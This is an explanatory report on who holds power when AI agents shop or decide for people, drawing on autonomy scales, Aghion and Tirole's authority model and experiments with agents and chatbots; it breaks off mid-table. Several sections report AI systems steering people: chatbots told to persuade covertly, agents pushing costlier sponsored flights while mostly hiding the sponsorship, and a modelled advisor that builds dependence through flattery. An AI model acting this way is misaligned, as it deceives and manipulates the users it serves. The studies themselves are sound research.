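# Who holds power when AI agents make or carry out decisions for people

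## What does it mean to have power over a decision that an AI agent makes?

An AI agent is a system, built on a language model, that plans and takes actions towards a goal with limited human input. A language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, learns from very large amounts of text to produce text. Engineers turn it into an agent by connecting it to tools such as a web browser, a mailbox or a payment card. People and organisations use agents to search, shop, book travel, answer customers and process cases. When they do, they delegate, which means they give another party authority to choose or act for them within some scope.

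People have long worried that someone they delegate to will serve somebody else. A lawyer or a department store's buyer is an identifiable person who usually has one employer, but several companies may influence what an AI agent does, and the person who asked for the result may know of only one.

Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, define agents in much the same words as above, but don't specify how much planning is enough or how little human input counts as limited. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 prominent agents, sets four conditions that can be applied to real products. A system must do most of a task without continuous input from its user. It must pursue a high-level goal by breaking it into steps, which in practice means using software tools at least three times on its own. It must be able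 to change something outside the conversation, and it must handle vague instructions across a range of tasks. A chatbot that only answers questions about laptops fails this test because it changes nothing outside the chat, but it may pass if it is given a browser and a saved payment card.

### Advising, acting after approval, acting alone

AI agents differ in how much they do before a person steps in, and most arrangements are one of three kinds. An agent that advises might compare laptops and leave the person to pick one and buy it. An agent that acts after approval fills the basket and waits for the person to agree before paying. An agent that decides and acts alone buys the laptop itself, and the person learns of the purchase from the receipt.

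Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, make finer distinctions based on the user's role. An operator does the planning and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any point. A consultant gives preferences and feedback while the agent leads. The agent contacts an approver only when it meets an obstacle or needs approval for a consequential step. An observer can only read the activity log and press an off-switch. Advice, as used here, roughly matches the operator's role, and collaborators and consultants fall somewhere between advice and approval. Such scales are older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation for remotely operated undersea equipment.

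Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's level of autonomy is a design decision. They show how a developer could build an imaginary agent at any of the five levels using the same model, tools and request (a report on the economic impact of generative AI). When the user is a consultant, the agent asks what the report should achieve. When the user is an approver, the agent has already picked a format and asks only for confirmation, so the user is answering a question that someone or something else has framed.

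Products on the market differ in the same way. Staufer and colleagues, whose data run to the end of 2025, found that OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent asks for approval before checkout. Perplexity's browser, Comet, goes ahead once the user has sent a request and gives them little chance to step in. Agents that businesses build with HubSpot's software can run in the background whenever an event, such as a change in a database, triggers them. ChatGPT Agent uses the same chat window for idle questions and actions on live websites, so users may not realise which of their requests will have effects outside the chat.

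Sources disagree somewhat about whether any AI agent on sale acts entirely alone. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and benchmarks, states that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. But Staufer and colleagues place Comet and the deployed HubSpot agents at or near the top of Feng's scale, which measures how far the user stays out of a task while it runs. The two positions probably conflict less than they seem to, because a narrow office routine can score very high on that scale even though a person chose its trigger, tools and purpose beforehand.

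### What "power over" means

Political scientists usually start from Robert Dahl's 1957 definition, which says that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Others thought this too narrow. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued in 1962 that A also has power by keeping an issue from ever being decided, and Steven Lukes later added that A may shape what B wants, so there may be no open conflict between them. The philosopher Seth Lazar, who draws on all of them, defines power in *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024) as, roughly, the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes (their beliefs and desires).

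In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) explains the three modes with Alice and Bob, who work for competing firms. Alice wants Bob's corporate secrets. If she breaks his arm, she acts directly on his interests and so exercises power, whatever he does next. If she threatens to have his arm broken unless he talks, she changes his options, because he can no longer stay silent without being harmed. She also changes his options if she hacks his computer to make it send her his emails. If she shows him evidence that disclosure would benefit society, she changes what he believes and wants.

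The same modes of power appear when an agent handles a decision. An agent affects a person's interests when it overpays on their card or rejects their claim for a benefit. It sets a buyer's options when it shortlists three laptops out of several hundred, and a shop also sets those options when it blocks the agent. The agent influences the buyer's beliefs when it describes one brand as unreliable in a summary, and it may create a desire for a feature by praising it enough.

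Dahl's formula alone would not cover all of this power, because it depends on changing a person's behaviour, and the user may do nothing when an agent acts alone. Anyone who can change what the agent buys can still leave her better or worse off, which is power over her under Lazar's definition.

Power, under this definition, is an ability, so a company that could reorder an agent's recommendations has power over the agent's users even if it never does so. Power is also not wrong in itself. Lazar separates "power over" from "power to", which means what somebody is able to get done, and an agent may well increase both. With an agent, a buyer who has no patience for technical specifications gains the power to compare forty laptops in a minute, while the company that ranks the laptops gains power over the buyer.

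Lazar measures power over people along three dimensions:

- **Degree** is how substantial and how robust the effects on a person are. An agent that picks a brand of washing-up liquid involves a low degree of power, and one that settles a claim for housing support a high one.
- **Scope** is how much of a person's life and how many of their choices the power reaches. An agent that only orders groceries has a narrow scope. One that also reads the mail, keeps the diary and invests the savings has a wide one.
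- **Concentration** is how many people one party has power over. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of their 30 agents rely on three families of models, OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, so a change to one family can reach the users of many separate products.

Slight power over each person can add up to a large effect. Suppose an agent provider handles a million laptop purchases and adjusts its ranking so that two in every hundred buyers buy the brand it favours instead of another. Hardly any buyer would notice, but the favoured brand would sell 20,000 more laptops. Lazar makes the same point with an evenly divided electorate, where moving each voter by a fraction of a per cent could decide the result. Kapoor and colleagues expect the degree, scope and concentration of power all to rise if the dominant agents are platform agents, which a platform company controls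 and designs to serve its own interests.

### The parties to one purchase

Suppose a mother asks an agent to buy her son a laptop for less than $800. At least eight parties have a part in what happens next.

| Party | In this purchase | What it can settle |
|---|---|---|
| User | The mother | The goal, the budget, which steps need her approval |
| Agent provider | The company that builds or runs the agent | The agent's standing instructions, how it ranks products, what it may do |
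| Model developer | The company that trained the underlying language model | How the model tends to read requests and weigh products |
| Host platform | The online shop where the agent acts | Whether the agent gets in, and what it can see and do there |
| Seller | The merchant offering the laptop, sometimes the shop itself | Price, stock and product description |
| Payment firm | The card network or digital wallet | Whether the payment goes through, and within what limits |
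| Standards body | Whoever writes the protocol through which agents and shops exchange orders | What an order must contain and how an agent identifies itself |
| People who never chose the agent | The son, and merchants whose laptops the agent passed over | Usually nothing |

One company often has several of these roles. OpenAI trains the GPT models, runs ChatGPT and has its own Agentic Commerce Protocol, a set of technical rules for orders that agents place. In November 2026 it also introduced a Wallet. Wahba's *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (2026) reports that the Wallet links to American Express, Visa and Mastercard and lets agents pay within limits the customer sets. The term "standards body" is therefore loose, since the body may compete with the firms that follow its standard. Retailers differ in how much access they give agents, and PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock.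 Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026) lists Amazon among those that block outside agents.

In other cases, two parties share power over an agent's decisions. A business that builds an agent with HubSpot's tools writes the instructions and sets the triggers, while HubSpot supplies the software and selects the model. Staufer and colleagues call such an agent a joint product that neither side fully controls. HubSpot cannot foresee every use, and the business cannot inspect the model's underlying behavior.

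Which parties have power over an order also depends on how the agent places it. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), a page of live data from a fraud-prevention company, distinguishes two routes. Some agents check out through a protocol, which the shop must support, and the shop hands its checkout to the agent. Others click through the shop's ordinary pages and fill in forms as a human visitor would, which requires no such arrangement. On Forter's network, the share of agents' orders placed through ordinary pages rose from 15% in the week of September 7, 2026 to 80% in the week of November 23. In between, Meta launched Muse, a free personal agent that uses the ordinary pages and that by late November placed about half of all the agent orders Forter saw. These figures come from one vendor, but they suggest how quickly influence can shift. A protocol's designers have little control over an order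 that bypasses it, while a shop can still try to detect and block the agent.

The parties can also have power over one another. Lazar points out that a system connecting people gives power to its designers and also gives some of those people power over others. A merchant who words a product description to catch an agent's attention has power over the buyer through the agent. Over time, agents also change the setting in which people shop. Forter already advises shops to publish product data that agents can read, and a shop that follows this advice has reorganized itself around agents for all its customers, including those who never use one.

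### How far people delegate in late 2026

Agents can now complete a purchase from search to payment, though not reliably. In autumn 2026 Visa sent 22 personal agents on 15 shopping trips each to buy a television, a laptop and a hair appliance. According to Wahba, only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. Many agents misread what the shopper wanted or failed to ask the right questions, such as whether the television had to work with games.

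Many people use AI, but far fewer are willing to let it make decisions for them. Rainie and Anderson (2026), in *Human Purpose in Peril*, found that 65% of US adults had used a language model in the week before their May survey, up from 52% in early 2025. Wahba reports that 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, while 23% trust it to handle transactions for them. In a separate survey, which Hale (2026) covered in *Report claims most of us now trust a personal AI agent more*, one in ten respondents would let an agent complete a transaction without their approval.

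Sales follow the same pattern. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026), citing the New York Times, reports that the payment company Stripe recorded $20 million in orders placed by agents from Black Friday to Cyber Monday 2026. Stripe's total payments over the same days a year earlier were $40 billion, so the agents' share was about 0.05 per cent. Forter counted 197 times as many agent orders as in the 2025 peak season, which is compatible with Stripe's figure if the starting point was close to zero. Advice is already a much bigger business. Wahba cites an estimate by the consulting firm Kearney that Amazon's own shopping assistant supported $12 billion in additional sales in 2025. In shopping, then, any power that agents now give someone comes mostly from influencing what people see and believe before they buy for themselves.

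Businesses may be further along. Staufer and colleagues cite a mid-2025 McKinsey survey in which 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents. Of the 30 agents in their own catalogue, 13 automate office work, and several of these run without human involvement once a business has set them up.

### Who might hold the power

A decision procedure turns a request into an outcome through a goal, instructions, a model, data, ranking, permitted actions and defaults. The user has an obvious claim to power over this procedure, since it starts from her request and she can withdraw the agent's authority. The agent provider writes the instructions and chooses when the agent stops to ask, and a separate developer may supply the model. A host platform can refuse the agent access. Those who write the standards decide what agents and shops can communicate to each other.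 Lazar would add the AI system itself, in cases where nobody effectively controls what it does. Perhaps no single party holds power over the decision, because each controls only part of the procedure and none controls the outcome.

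## How does delegation move power from persuading people to controlling how decisions are made?

Suppose a laptop maker wants the mother to buy its model for her son. If she does her own shopping, the maker has to persuade her with an advertisement, a discount or a good place on the shop's page. If an agent shops for her, the maker may get further by influencing whoever decides how the agent ranks laptops, and she might never learn that anyone tried.

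### Four ways to change what someone buys

Others can try to change what a person ends up with by giving her an order, persuading her, arranging her options, or setting the procedure that decides for her.

| Route | Example | What she must notice or accept | Where she could resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | Her son's school requires a particular model | She must know the rule and accept that the school may make it | She can refuse, complain, or buy another model and take the consequences |
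| Persuasion | A salesperson recommends the model | She must pay attention and come to believe it | She can doubt the claim, check it or ask someone else |
| Arranging options | A shop stocks only that model under $800 | She must choose from what is in front of her | She can try another shop, if she suspects that something is missing |
| Setting the procedure | Someone adds a rule to the agent's ranking that favours the model | Nothing at the time of purchase, though she agreed earlier to let the agent choose | She can inspect the result, change her instructions or drop the agent, if she sees a reason to |

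An order works only if the person who receives it obeys. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) quotes the economist Herbert Simon, who observed in 1951 that a worker lets a boss choose his actions only within an "area of acceptance". A school rule requiring a $3,000 laptop would probably fall outside that area.

Persuading someone requires her attention and then her agreement, and she can withhold either. Arranging her options requires less from her. Lazar borrows the legal scholar Roger Brownsword's idea of "technological management", which means making unwanted conduct impossible instead of punishing it, as copyright software does when it blocks a copy. Nobody has to convince the person who wanted the copy. That person at least knows the software stopped her, whereas a shopper who sees three laptops may not know there was a fourth.

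Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk (2019) show in *Persuasion Meets Delegation* that persuading a decision-maker by restricting what she knows and restricting what she may choose are generally equivalent problems for the party that does the restricting, so a solution to one also solves the other. The difference still matters to the decision-maker, because she can check a claim she doubts but has nothing to check when a product is left out of her options.

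When an agent both shortlists laptops and describes them, a single procedure determines which laptops the shopper sees and what the shopper is told about them. Changing a small part of that procedure may be enough to change the result. In a simulation in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, Li (2026) shifted a shopping assistant's recommendations by changing only the question the assistant asked the shopper. If the agent also pays, nobody has to obey, believe or choose anything at the moment of purchase.

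### Formal and real authority

Long before language models, the economists Aghion and Tirole modeled this situation by separating formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. For example, shareholders formally control a company's board, but top executives may dominate it. Those executives, in turn, often rubber-stamp projects that the divisions below them propose.

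The model has a principal, who holds the right to decide, and a subordinate, who investigates possible projects and proposes one. Here the user can stand in for the principal and the AI agent for the subordinate. Each of them may or may not find out what the laptops on offer are really worth. The user finds out with probability E, which rises with the effort she puts in, and the agent finds out with probability e. If the user is informed, she buys her own favourite, whatever the agent proposes. If only the agent is informed, it proposes its favourite and she accepts. If neither is informed, she buys nothing. The agent therefore has real authority with probability

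(1 − E) × e

If an agent is informed about nine purchases in ten (e = 0.9) and the user about one in five (E = 0.2), the agent has real authority with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. If the user gets busier and checks less, so that E falls to 0.05, that probability rises to 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, even though the agent knows no more than before and she has given it no new rights.

The buyer is sensible to accept the proposal because some laptops are bad enough that she would rather buy nothing than pick blindly, while under the model's assumptions the agent's favourite is always worth something to her. If an agent might propose something harmful, her right to refuse still gives her some power, even if she is uninformed. As Aghion and Tirole point out, she can refuse until the agent discloses evidence she can verify that rules out the harmful options.

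What she loses by accepting depends on how well the agent's aims match hers, which Aghion and Tirole call congruence and write as α. If her own favourite is worth B to her, the agent's favourite is worth α × B on average. In the simplest version of the model, α is the probability that both have the same favourite. Her expected gain, before she subtracts the cost of her own research, is

E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B

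Say that the right laptop is worth $100 more to her than buying nothing. Her expected gain is then:

| | No agent | Agent with α = 0.8 | Agent with α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E = 0.2 | $20.00 | $77.60 | $34.40 |
| E = 0.05 | $5.00 | $73.40 | $22.10 |

The agent has the same real authority whether α is 0.8 or 0.2, so we can't tell from the amount of control it has gained whether she is better or worse off. She does better with even a poorly matched agent than with the same amount of research and no agent. People can therefore have good reason to delegate to an agent that doesn't fully share their aims. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) lists some of the gains, including cheaper access to expertise, help where no professional is available, and alternatives that users would not otherwise have considered.

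The comparison somewhat overstates the agent's benefit, because a user without one would do more research. Without an agent, each extra percentage point of E is worth $1 to her. With a well-matched agent, it is worth only 28 cents, because the agent would usually have found her something nearly as good. A good agent therefore gives its user a reason to stop checking, which increases its real authority without anyone deceiving her. Aghion and Tirole treat α as fixed, but a company that runs an agent can change α with an update, and a user who looks into one purchase in twenty may take a long time to find out.

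E can be low for reasons other than trust. Aghion and Tirole show that a subordinate gains real authority when the boss has too many decisions to supervise or a decision is urgent. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) point out in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* that an AI agent's supervisor may see only the final output when the step that mattered came earlier, in a search or in a task the agent passed to another service. The agent may also act faster than anyone could review its actions.

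By the same arithmetic, an agent that buys without asking has real authority whenever it is informed, which is 90% of the time. An approval step lets the user overrule the agent, but this matters only when both are informed, which happens 18% of the time if E is 0.2 and 4.5% of the time if E is 0.05. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies this theory to AI systems that support managers and similarly concludes that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if managers keep the formal sign-off.

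Real authority is hard to measure, but Aghion and Tirole suggest a few signs of it, including whom others try to influence. Merchants already try to influence agents by rewriting their product data so that agents can read it. But personal favors don't work on software, so a merchant that wants more than a readable product page has to win over the people who configure the agent.

### An agent with no ambition of its own

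In Aghion and Tirole's model, the subordinate favours projects that bring him perks, experience or an easier job. A shopping agent gets none of these from choosing a laptop, so its preference for one laptop over another must come from somewhere else. *Generative AI as Economic Agents* (Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins, 2024) treats an AI system as if it had its own preferences, which come from its training and set-up and are not directly controlled by the user.

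In one of Immorlica and colleagues' examples, a user describes what she wants and an agent searches the options. The agent's designer has attached a penalty to some options to steer the agent away from problematic results. Suppose laptop A is worth 90 points to the user and laptop B is worth 80. If the designer puts a penalty of 15 on laptop A, the agent scores it at 75 and returns laptop B. A user who knew about the penalty could cancel it by overstating how much she likes laptop A by 15 points, but a user who doesn't know describes her wishes honestly and gets laptop B. Immorlica and colleagues assume that she can veto the result, but she has little reason to veto a laptop that looks good.

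In *The Authority Resolution Framework*, Shariff (2026) argues that AI agents' lack of ambition concentrates power rather than making them neutral or spreading power more widely. He starts from Max Weber's distinction between the right to give a command and the probability that people will obey it. Human staff delay, reinterpret and sometimes refuse commands. By contrast, an agent with no wish to gain authority for itself is a "perfect instrument" for whoever controls a few design decisions: what it aims at, what it may do, and which data it consults, including the data it uses to determine whether it has permission to act.

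A department store buyer told to favour a poor supplier can object, leak the instruction to a journalist or quietly ignore it. An agent with the same rule in its ranking will probably apply it to every order. Shariff adds that these design decisions are often made by engineers and procurement staff or set by a vendor's defaults, which an organisation's records of who may decide what don't cover. He recommends independent audits, so that the people who configure an agent aren't the only ones who review its configuration.

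His framework is a proposal that he has not yet tried out in any organisation. "Perfect" also seems too strong. *The social consequences of AI delegation* notes that language models carry values from their training that users never chose, and developers probably didn't choose all of them either. Lazar raises the case of a system that nobody effectively controls, which would not be anyone's instrument. An agent that misreads its user's request can also misread its provider's instructions. Still, the argument only requires an agent to follow its configuration more reliably than a human employee follows orders, which is plausible for a simple rule about which laptop to prefer.

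### What persuasion achieves when people still choose

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tests how far persuasion gets when people still make the choice themselves. It reports two experiments run in early 2026 with 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States. Each participant browsed a catalogue of 5,495 real Kindle titles and picked one to receive. Some used an ordinary search page, and others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so a person choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

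| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

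Detection accuracy measures what share of the books a participant named as promoted were sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

The chat format by itself made little difference, since the gap between the search page and the neutral chatbot was not statistically significant. Instructing the chatbot to persuade made a large difference. Labels hardly helped, as the fall from 61.2% to 55.5% could be chance. The chatbots seem to have persuaded people largely by making the alternatives less appealing. Sponsored books were chosen most often in conversations where the model added caveats to the other books or described them briefly and flatly, though this is only a correlation because the models chose their own tactics.

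After choosing, participants could keep the book or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant difference between the groups. Salvi and colleagues infer that the chatbots had genuinely convinced people, but this is doubtful because most people in every group preferred a dollar to the book they had just picked. The catalogue's average price was $7.40, so many of them can't have cared much which book they got. The researchers also caution that they tested one kind of product in one session. A mother spending $800 of her own money might be harder to persuade.

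Even the most successful chatbot failed to persuade 39% of its users. An agent that could place the order itself would not have needed to persuade them. The experiment also shows that persuasion can depend on how a model is configured. The researchers wrote an instruction, and five models from five companies followed it, trying to talk users into a book in about 1,200 conversations, with no significant differences between the models.

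*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) suggests that the companies that build and control the most persuasive AI systems could gain leverage over both sides of a contest, even if both sides have equal access to those systems. In that study, the effect of talking to the AI had shrunk a good deal after five to ten months but was still detectable, while the effect of the human persuaders was not.

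### Losing control through advice alone

Persuasion can also turn into control over the procedure gradually, without the user ever agreeing to delegate. In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, Oberman (2026) models an advisor that can only talk. He gives the example of a driver who starts asking an assistant for directions. The assistant is usually right, so the driver stops checking. A year later, the driver still wants to go to the same places but follows the assistant turn by turn and could not reconstruct the route alone.

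In the model, a number ε between 0 and 1 stands for reliance. In each round, the person follows the advice with probability ε and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. Reliance then changes:

next ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

Here δ is the rate at which the habit fades, and η measures how strongly the advisor's latest message builds dependence, for example through flattery. A rise in ε has much the same effect as a fall in E in Aghion and Tirole's model, where the user decides how closely to look. The difference is that the advisor's messages can change ε.

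The advisor's reward is the user's approval in each round. A plain, helpful answer gets the most approval in the current round. A message that builds dependence gets slightly less, but a more reliant user second-guesses the advisor less and approves more in every later round. Building dependence therefore increases the advisor's total reward only if the relationship lasts long enough.

In Oberman's numerical example, a manipulative message lowers approval by 0.1 at once and raises it by 0.01 in each later round, and the advisor discounts each round by 5% relative to the one before. In a session of 15 rounds, the 14 later rounds add back about 0.097 in total, slightly less than the initial loss. In a session of 16 rounds, they add back about 0.102, so manipulation becomes worthwhile. If the session has no limit and the habit does not fade, the advisor's best course is to keep building dependence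 until the user follows it about 47% of the time.

A safety check before launch does not prevent this, because reliance starts low and grows only with use. Oberman finds that two other safeguards partly prevent it. An outside limit on reliance, which the conversation can't change, limits how much control the person can lose. Wiping the advisor's memory often enough removes the incentive to build dependence. Neither safeguard restores what the person has already lost through past steering.

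These proofs are about a deliberately simple model. Oberman leaves out changes in what people want, and people who use advice to form their own plan, such as a driver who infers from a suggested turn that there is traffic ahead and takes a third route. There is some evidence that people do come to rely on advice without forming their own plan. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with a language model, describes cases of 15 to more than 200 exchanges in which users handed over decisions about medical treatment, money and relationships and accepted the answers with little thought of their own. These cases illustrate the severe end of the pattern, and they don't show whether the language model's messages caused the reliance or the users arrived with it.

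### Don't people have to be persuaded to delegate first?

Power arguably still begins with persuasion, since nobody has to use an agent and somebody must first convince people to do so. People don't hand over decisions indiscriminately. Participants in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) distinguished between how much work an AI should do and who should keep authority over consequential decisions. The students in *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) gave an agent wide latitude for advice and low-stakes work, but wanted to confirm any action that was irreversible or that other people would see. A company that hopes to control purchases through an agent has to overcome this caution, and most haven't yet.

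But agreeing to delegate is different from agreeing with what the agent later does. The mother only has to believe that the agent is convenient and reasonably competent. Nobody has to convince her that laptop B is better than laptop A, or even raise the question with her. Her one decision to delegate may cover hundreds of purchases, including some she hadn't thought of when she made it. The company that persuaded her to delegate may also not be the one that influences the ranking two years later.

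She may also be cautious about the wrong thing. The students in *Assistant or Actor?* felt more regret about delegating when an agent did something they had not authorised than when it produced a wrong result. A steered purchase can stay within what she authorised, because the agent still buys a laptop for less than $800, as she asked. Other people affected by the purchase, such as her son, never get to agree or refuse.

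The objection is strongest after the purchase, because the user can stop delegating. A provider that serves her badly risks losing her, so in a sense it has to keep persuading her to stay. But this restrains the provider only to the extent that she can recognise a bad result, and the e-book experiment suggests she may not. Only 22% of the people who talked to a chatbot with open instructions to persuade reported noticing any bias.

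## What do experiments show about who steers an agent's choices?

A buyer who doesn't notice that something steered her purchase can't work out who steered it. Researchers can more easily find out, because they can give the same agent the same shopping task thousands of times and change one thing at a time, such as a product's place on the page or the provider's instructions.

### A mock shop with eight products

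Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop called ACES and sent AI agents to buy from it. Each page shows eight products in two rows of four, copied from real Amazon listings. All eight belong to one of eight categories, such as toothpaste or washing machines. The agent receives a screenshot and a request to pick a good product for a typical person with no stated requirements. It explains its reasoning and puts one product in the basket.

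For the main experiment, the researchers generated 500 versions of the page in each category. They shuffled the products, varied their prices, ratings and review counts, and randomly attached three tags: "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" (the shop's own endorsement) and a warning that only a few were left. Because positions and tags were random, the products' quality can't explain why some positions and tags did better than others.

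The researchers then fitted a conditional logit, a standard statistical model of how people choose among alternatives. It gives each product a score:

score = position + tags + a × ln(price) + b × rating + c × ln(number of reviews) + the product's own appeal

The last term covers whatever stays the same about a product, such as its brand and photo. The probability that the agent picks a product is then

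exp(its score) ÷ the sum of exp(score) over all eight products

For Claude Sonnet 4, a place in the top row adds 1.224 to the score. Since exp(1.224) is about 3.4, the model would choose the upper of two otherwise identical products in the same column about 3.4 times as often as the lower one. Other changes multiply a product's odds as follows:

| Change to one product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
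|---|---|---|---|
| Top row instead of bottom row | × 3.4 | × 2.8 | × 1.4 |
| "Overall Pick" tag | × 2.9 | × 2.2 | × 6.7 |
| "Sponsored" tag | × 0.87 | × 0.78 | × 0.77 |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | × 1.6 | × 2.3 | × 1.7 |
| Twice as many reviews | × 1.3 | × 1.7 | × 1.4 |
| Twice the price | × 0.32 | × 0.33 | × 0.22 |

The shopping platform has a good deal of influence over what agents buy because it decides which sellers get the top row and the "Overall Pick" tag. A seller that moved up from the bottom row could roughly double its price and still sell as often to Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it could raise its price by only about 17%.

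The best spot also depends on the model. If all eight products were identical, Claude Sonnet 4 would pick the one second from the left in the top row 27% of the time, and GPT-4.1 would pick the one in the top left corner 37% of the time. An even split would be 12.5%. A shop would therefore have to know which model an agent was using to make full use of its layout.

### The model, the user and the seller

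Given the same eight products, Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it about 25% of the time. In some categories, a few products took nearly all the sales. For instance, the agents never picked the staplers from Amazon Basics or Arrow.

An update to a model can change which products sell, even if the shop changes nothing. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model went from favouring products in the bottom row to favouring those in the top row, and market share shifted substantially between products. Google probably didn't intend this, but a developer could presumably learn to redirect demand on purpose.

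Some of the agents' choices seem to serve nobody. When one product had a rating 0.1 stars higher than otherwise identical rivals, Claude Sonnet 4 chose one of the rivals 29% of the time. GPT-4.1 failed to choose a slightly cheaper but otherwise identical product in about 9% of trials.

Users had only partial control over these habits. Telling the agent to ignore position made little difference. Adding an instruction to prioritise price made it much more sensitive to price and less responsive to the shop's endorsement, but some position bias remained. This bias remained even when Allouah and colleagues replaced the web page with a plain ranked list of product data, such as an agent might receive through a protocol. Shoppers seem to have more influence when they say what they want than when they tell the agent which bias to avoid.

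Sellers can influence an agent through their product descriptions. The researchers gave a second AI model the page, one product's features and every product's market share, and asked it to rewrite that product's description without inventing features. They repeated the same 200 shopping trips with the new description. The product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. The change was not statistically significant in three-quarters of the cases, but one phone cover gained 23.6 points. Only one seller rewrote its description at a time, so the gains might shrink if every seller did the same.

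### Newer models and the price of a sentence

The models in this study date from 2025. In a later poster, Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues report the same general pattern for Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. Position effects differed between models, "Sponsored" tags reduced a product's chances of being chosen, and the shop's endorsement raised them. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes ABxLab, a separate web-shop experiment in which prices, ratings and short persuasive texts substantially shifted agents' choices.

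Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, found that agents inspect more listings than people do, and that a listing's position affects their final choice mostly at low reasoning effort. Longer reasoning uses more computing power, so a provider that cuts back on it may unintentionally give the shop more influence.

Counting how often an agent picks a product can hide how strong an influence is, because once the agent picks that product nearly every time, the count can barely rise. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) instead measured influence in money. They showed pairs of closely matched headphones or coffee machines to seven AI models and added one sentence to the description of one product, such as "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." They then raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time.

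When prices were equal, six kinds of added text each won at least 95% of choices, but their monetary value ranged from 1.6% to 21.4% of the price. A seller of $100 headphones could charge $1.60 to $21.40 more, depending on the text, before losing the advantage it gave.

Popularity may indicate quality, so an agent that responds to a sales figure isn't necessarily making a mistake. But the agents in this test had no way to check the claims. Wording also mattered even when it added no information. Saying "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" instead of "1 in 10 buyers returns it" produced one of the largest premiums.

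Buecheler and colleagues also found that models tend to choose whichever product comes first. Researchers can easily miss this if they swap the order of two products in half the trials, because an agent that always picks the first will choose each product 50% of the time, as if it had no preference. In a real shop, the platform sets the order and doesn't balance it this way.

### When the company behind the agent has a sponsor

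Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, changed the agent's instructions instead of the page. Their agent is a platform agent because it works for a flight-booking site, which earns commission from certain airlines. The site's standing instructions encourage the agent to favour those airlines but don't require it to. A user asks for help getting to Mumbai, and the agent can recommend a sponsored flight for $1,200 to $1,500 or a similar unsponsored one for $500 to $700. The researchers chose the sponsors at random for each trial, so a model's bias for or against particular airlines can't explain the results.

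Eighteen of 23 models recommended the more expensive sponsored flight over half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. So the same instruction from a provider can have very different effects, depending on how the developer trained the model.

In another test, the user asked to book with a particular airline that wasn't a sponsor. GPT-5.1 brought up a sponsored alternative 88% of the time, and Grok 4.1 Fast always did. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about either flight, but on average, 65% of the replies that mentioned the sponsored flight did not disclose the sponsorship. A user could check every fact in such a reply without learning that the site had an interest in the booking.

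The models also recommended the sponsored flight more often to users who seemed well off (64% on average) than to those who seemed poor (49%). How much the site would earn had much less effect. When Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the tests in *Just Ask for a Table*, raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed GPT-3.5 Turbo's recommendation rate by at most 7 percentage points, while raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed it by about 80 points. The model evidently followed a suggestion in its instructions and adjusted for what the user could afford, rather than maximising the company's income.

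A provider doesn't fully control an agent that runs on another company's model. Wu and colleagues also told the models to act only in the customer's interest. Many then recommended the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini generally recommended it more, often over 90% of the time. Claude 4.5 Opus, without extended reasoning, recommended it much less whether the instructions told it to favour the customer, the company or both equally. A provider could therefore tell its agent to put users first and get the opposite result.

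### How a user can overrule a sponsor

Maier and colleagues tested ten openly available models and two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. They added a sentence of at most thirty tokens (words or parts of words) to the user's request and measured how often each model recommended the sponsored flight.

| What the user added | Ten open models | Two OpenAI models |
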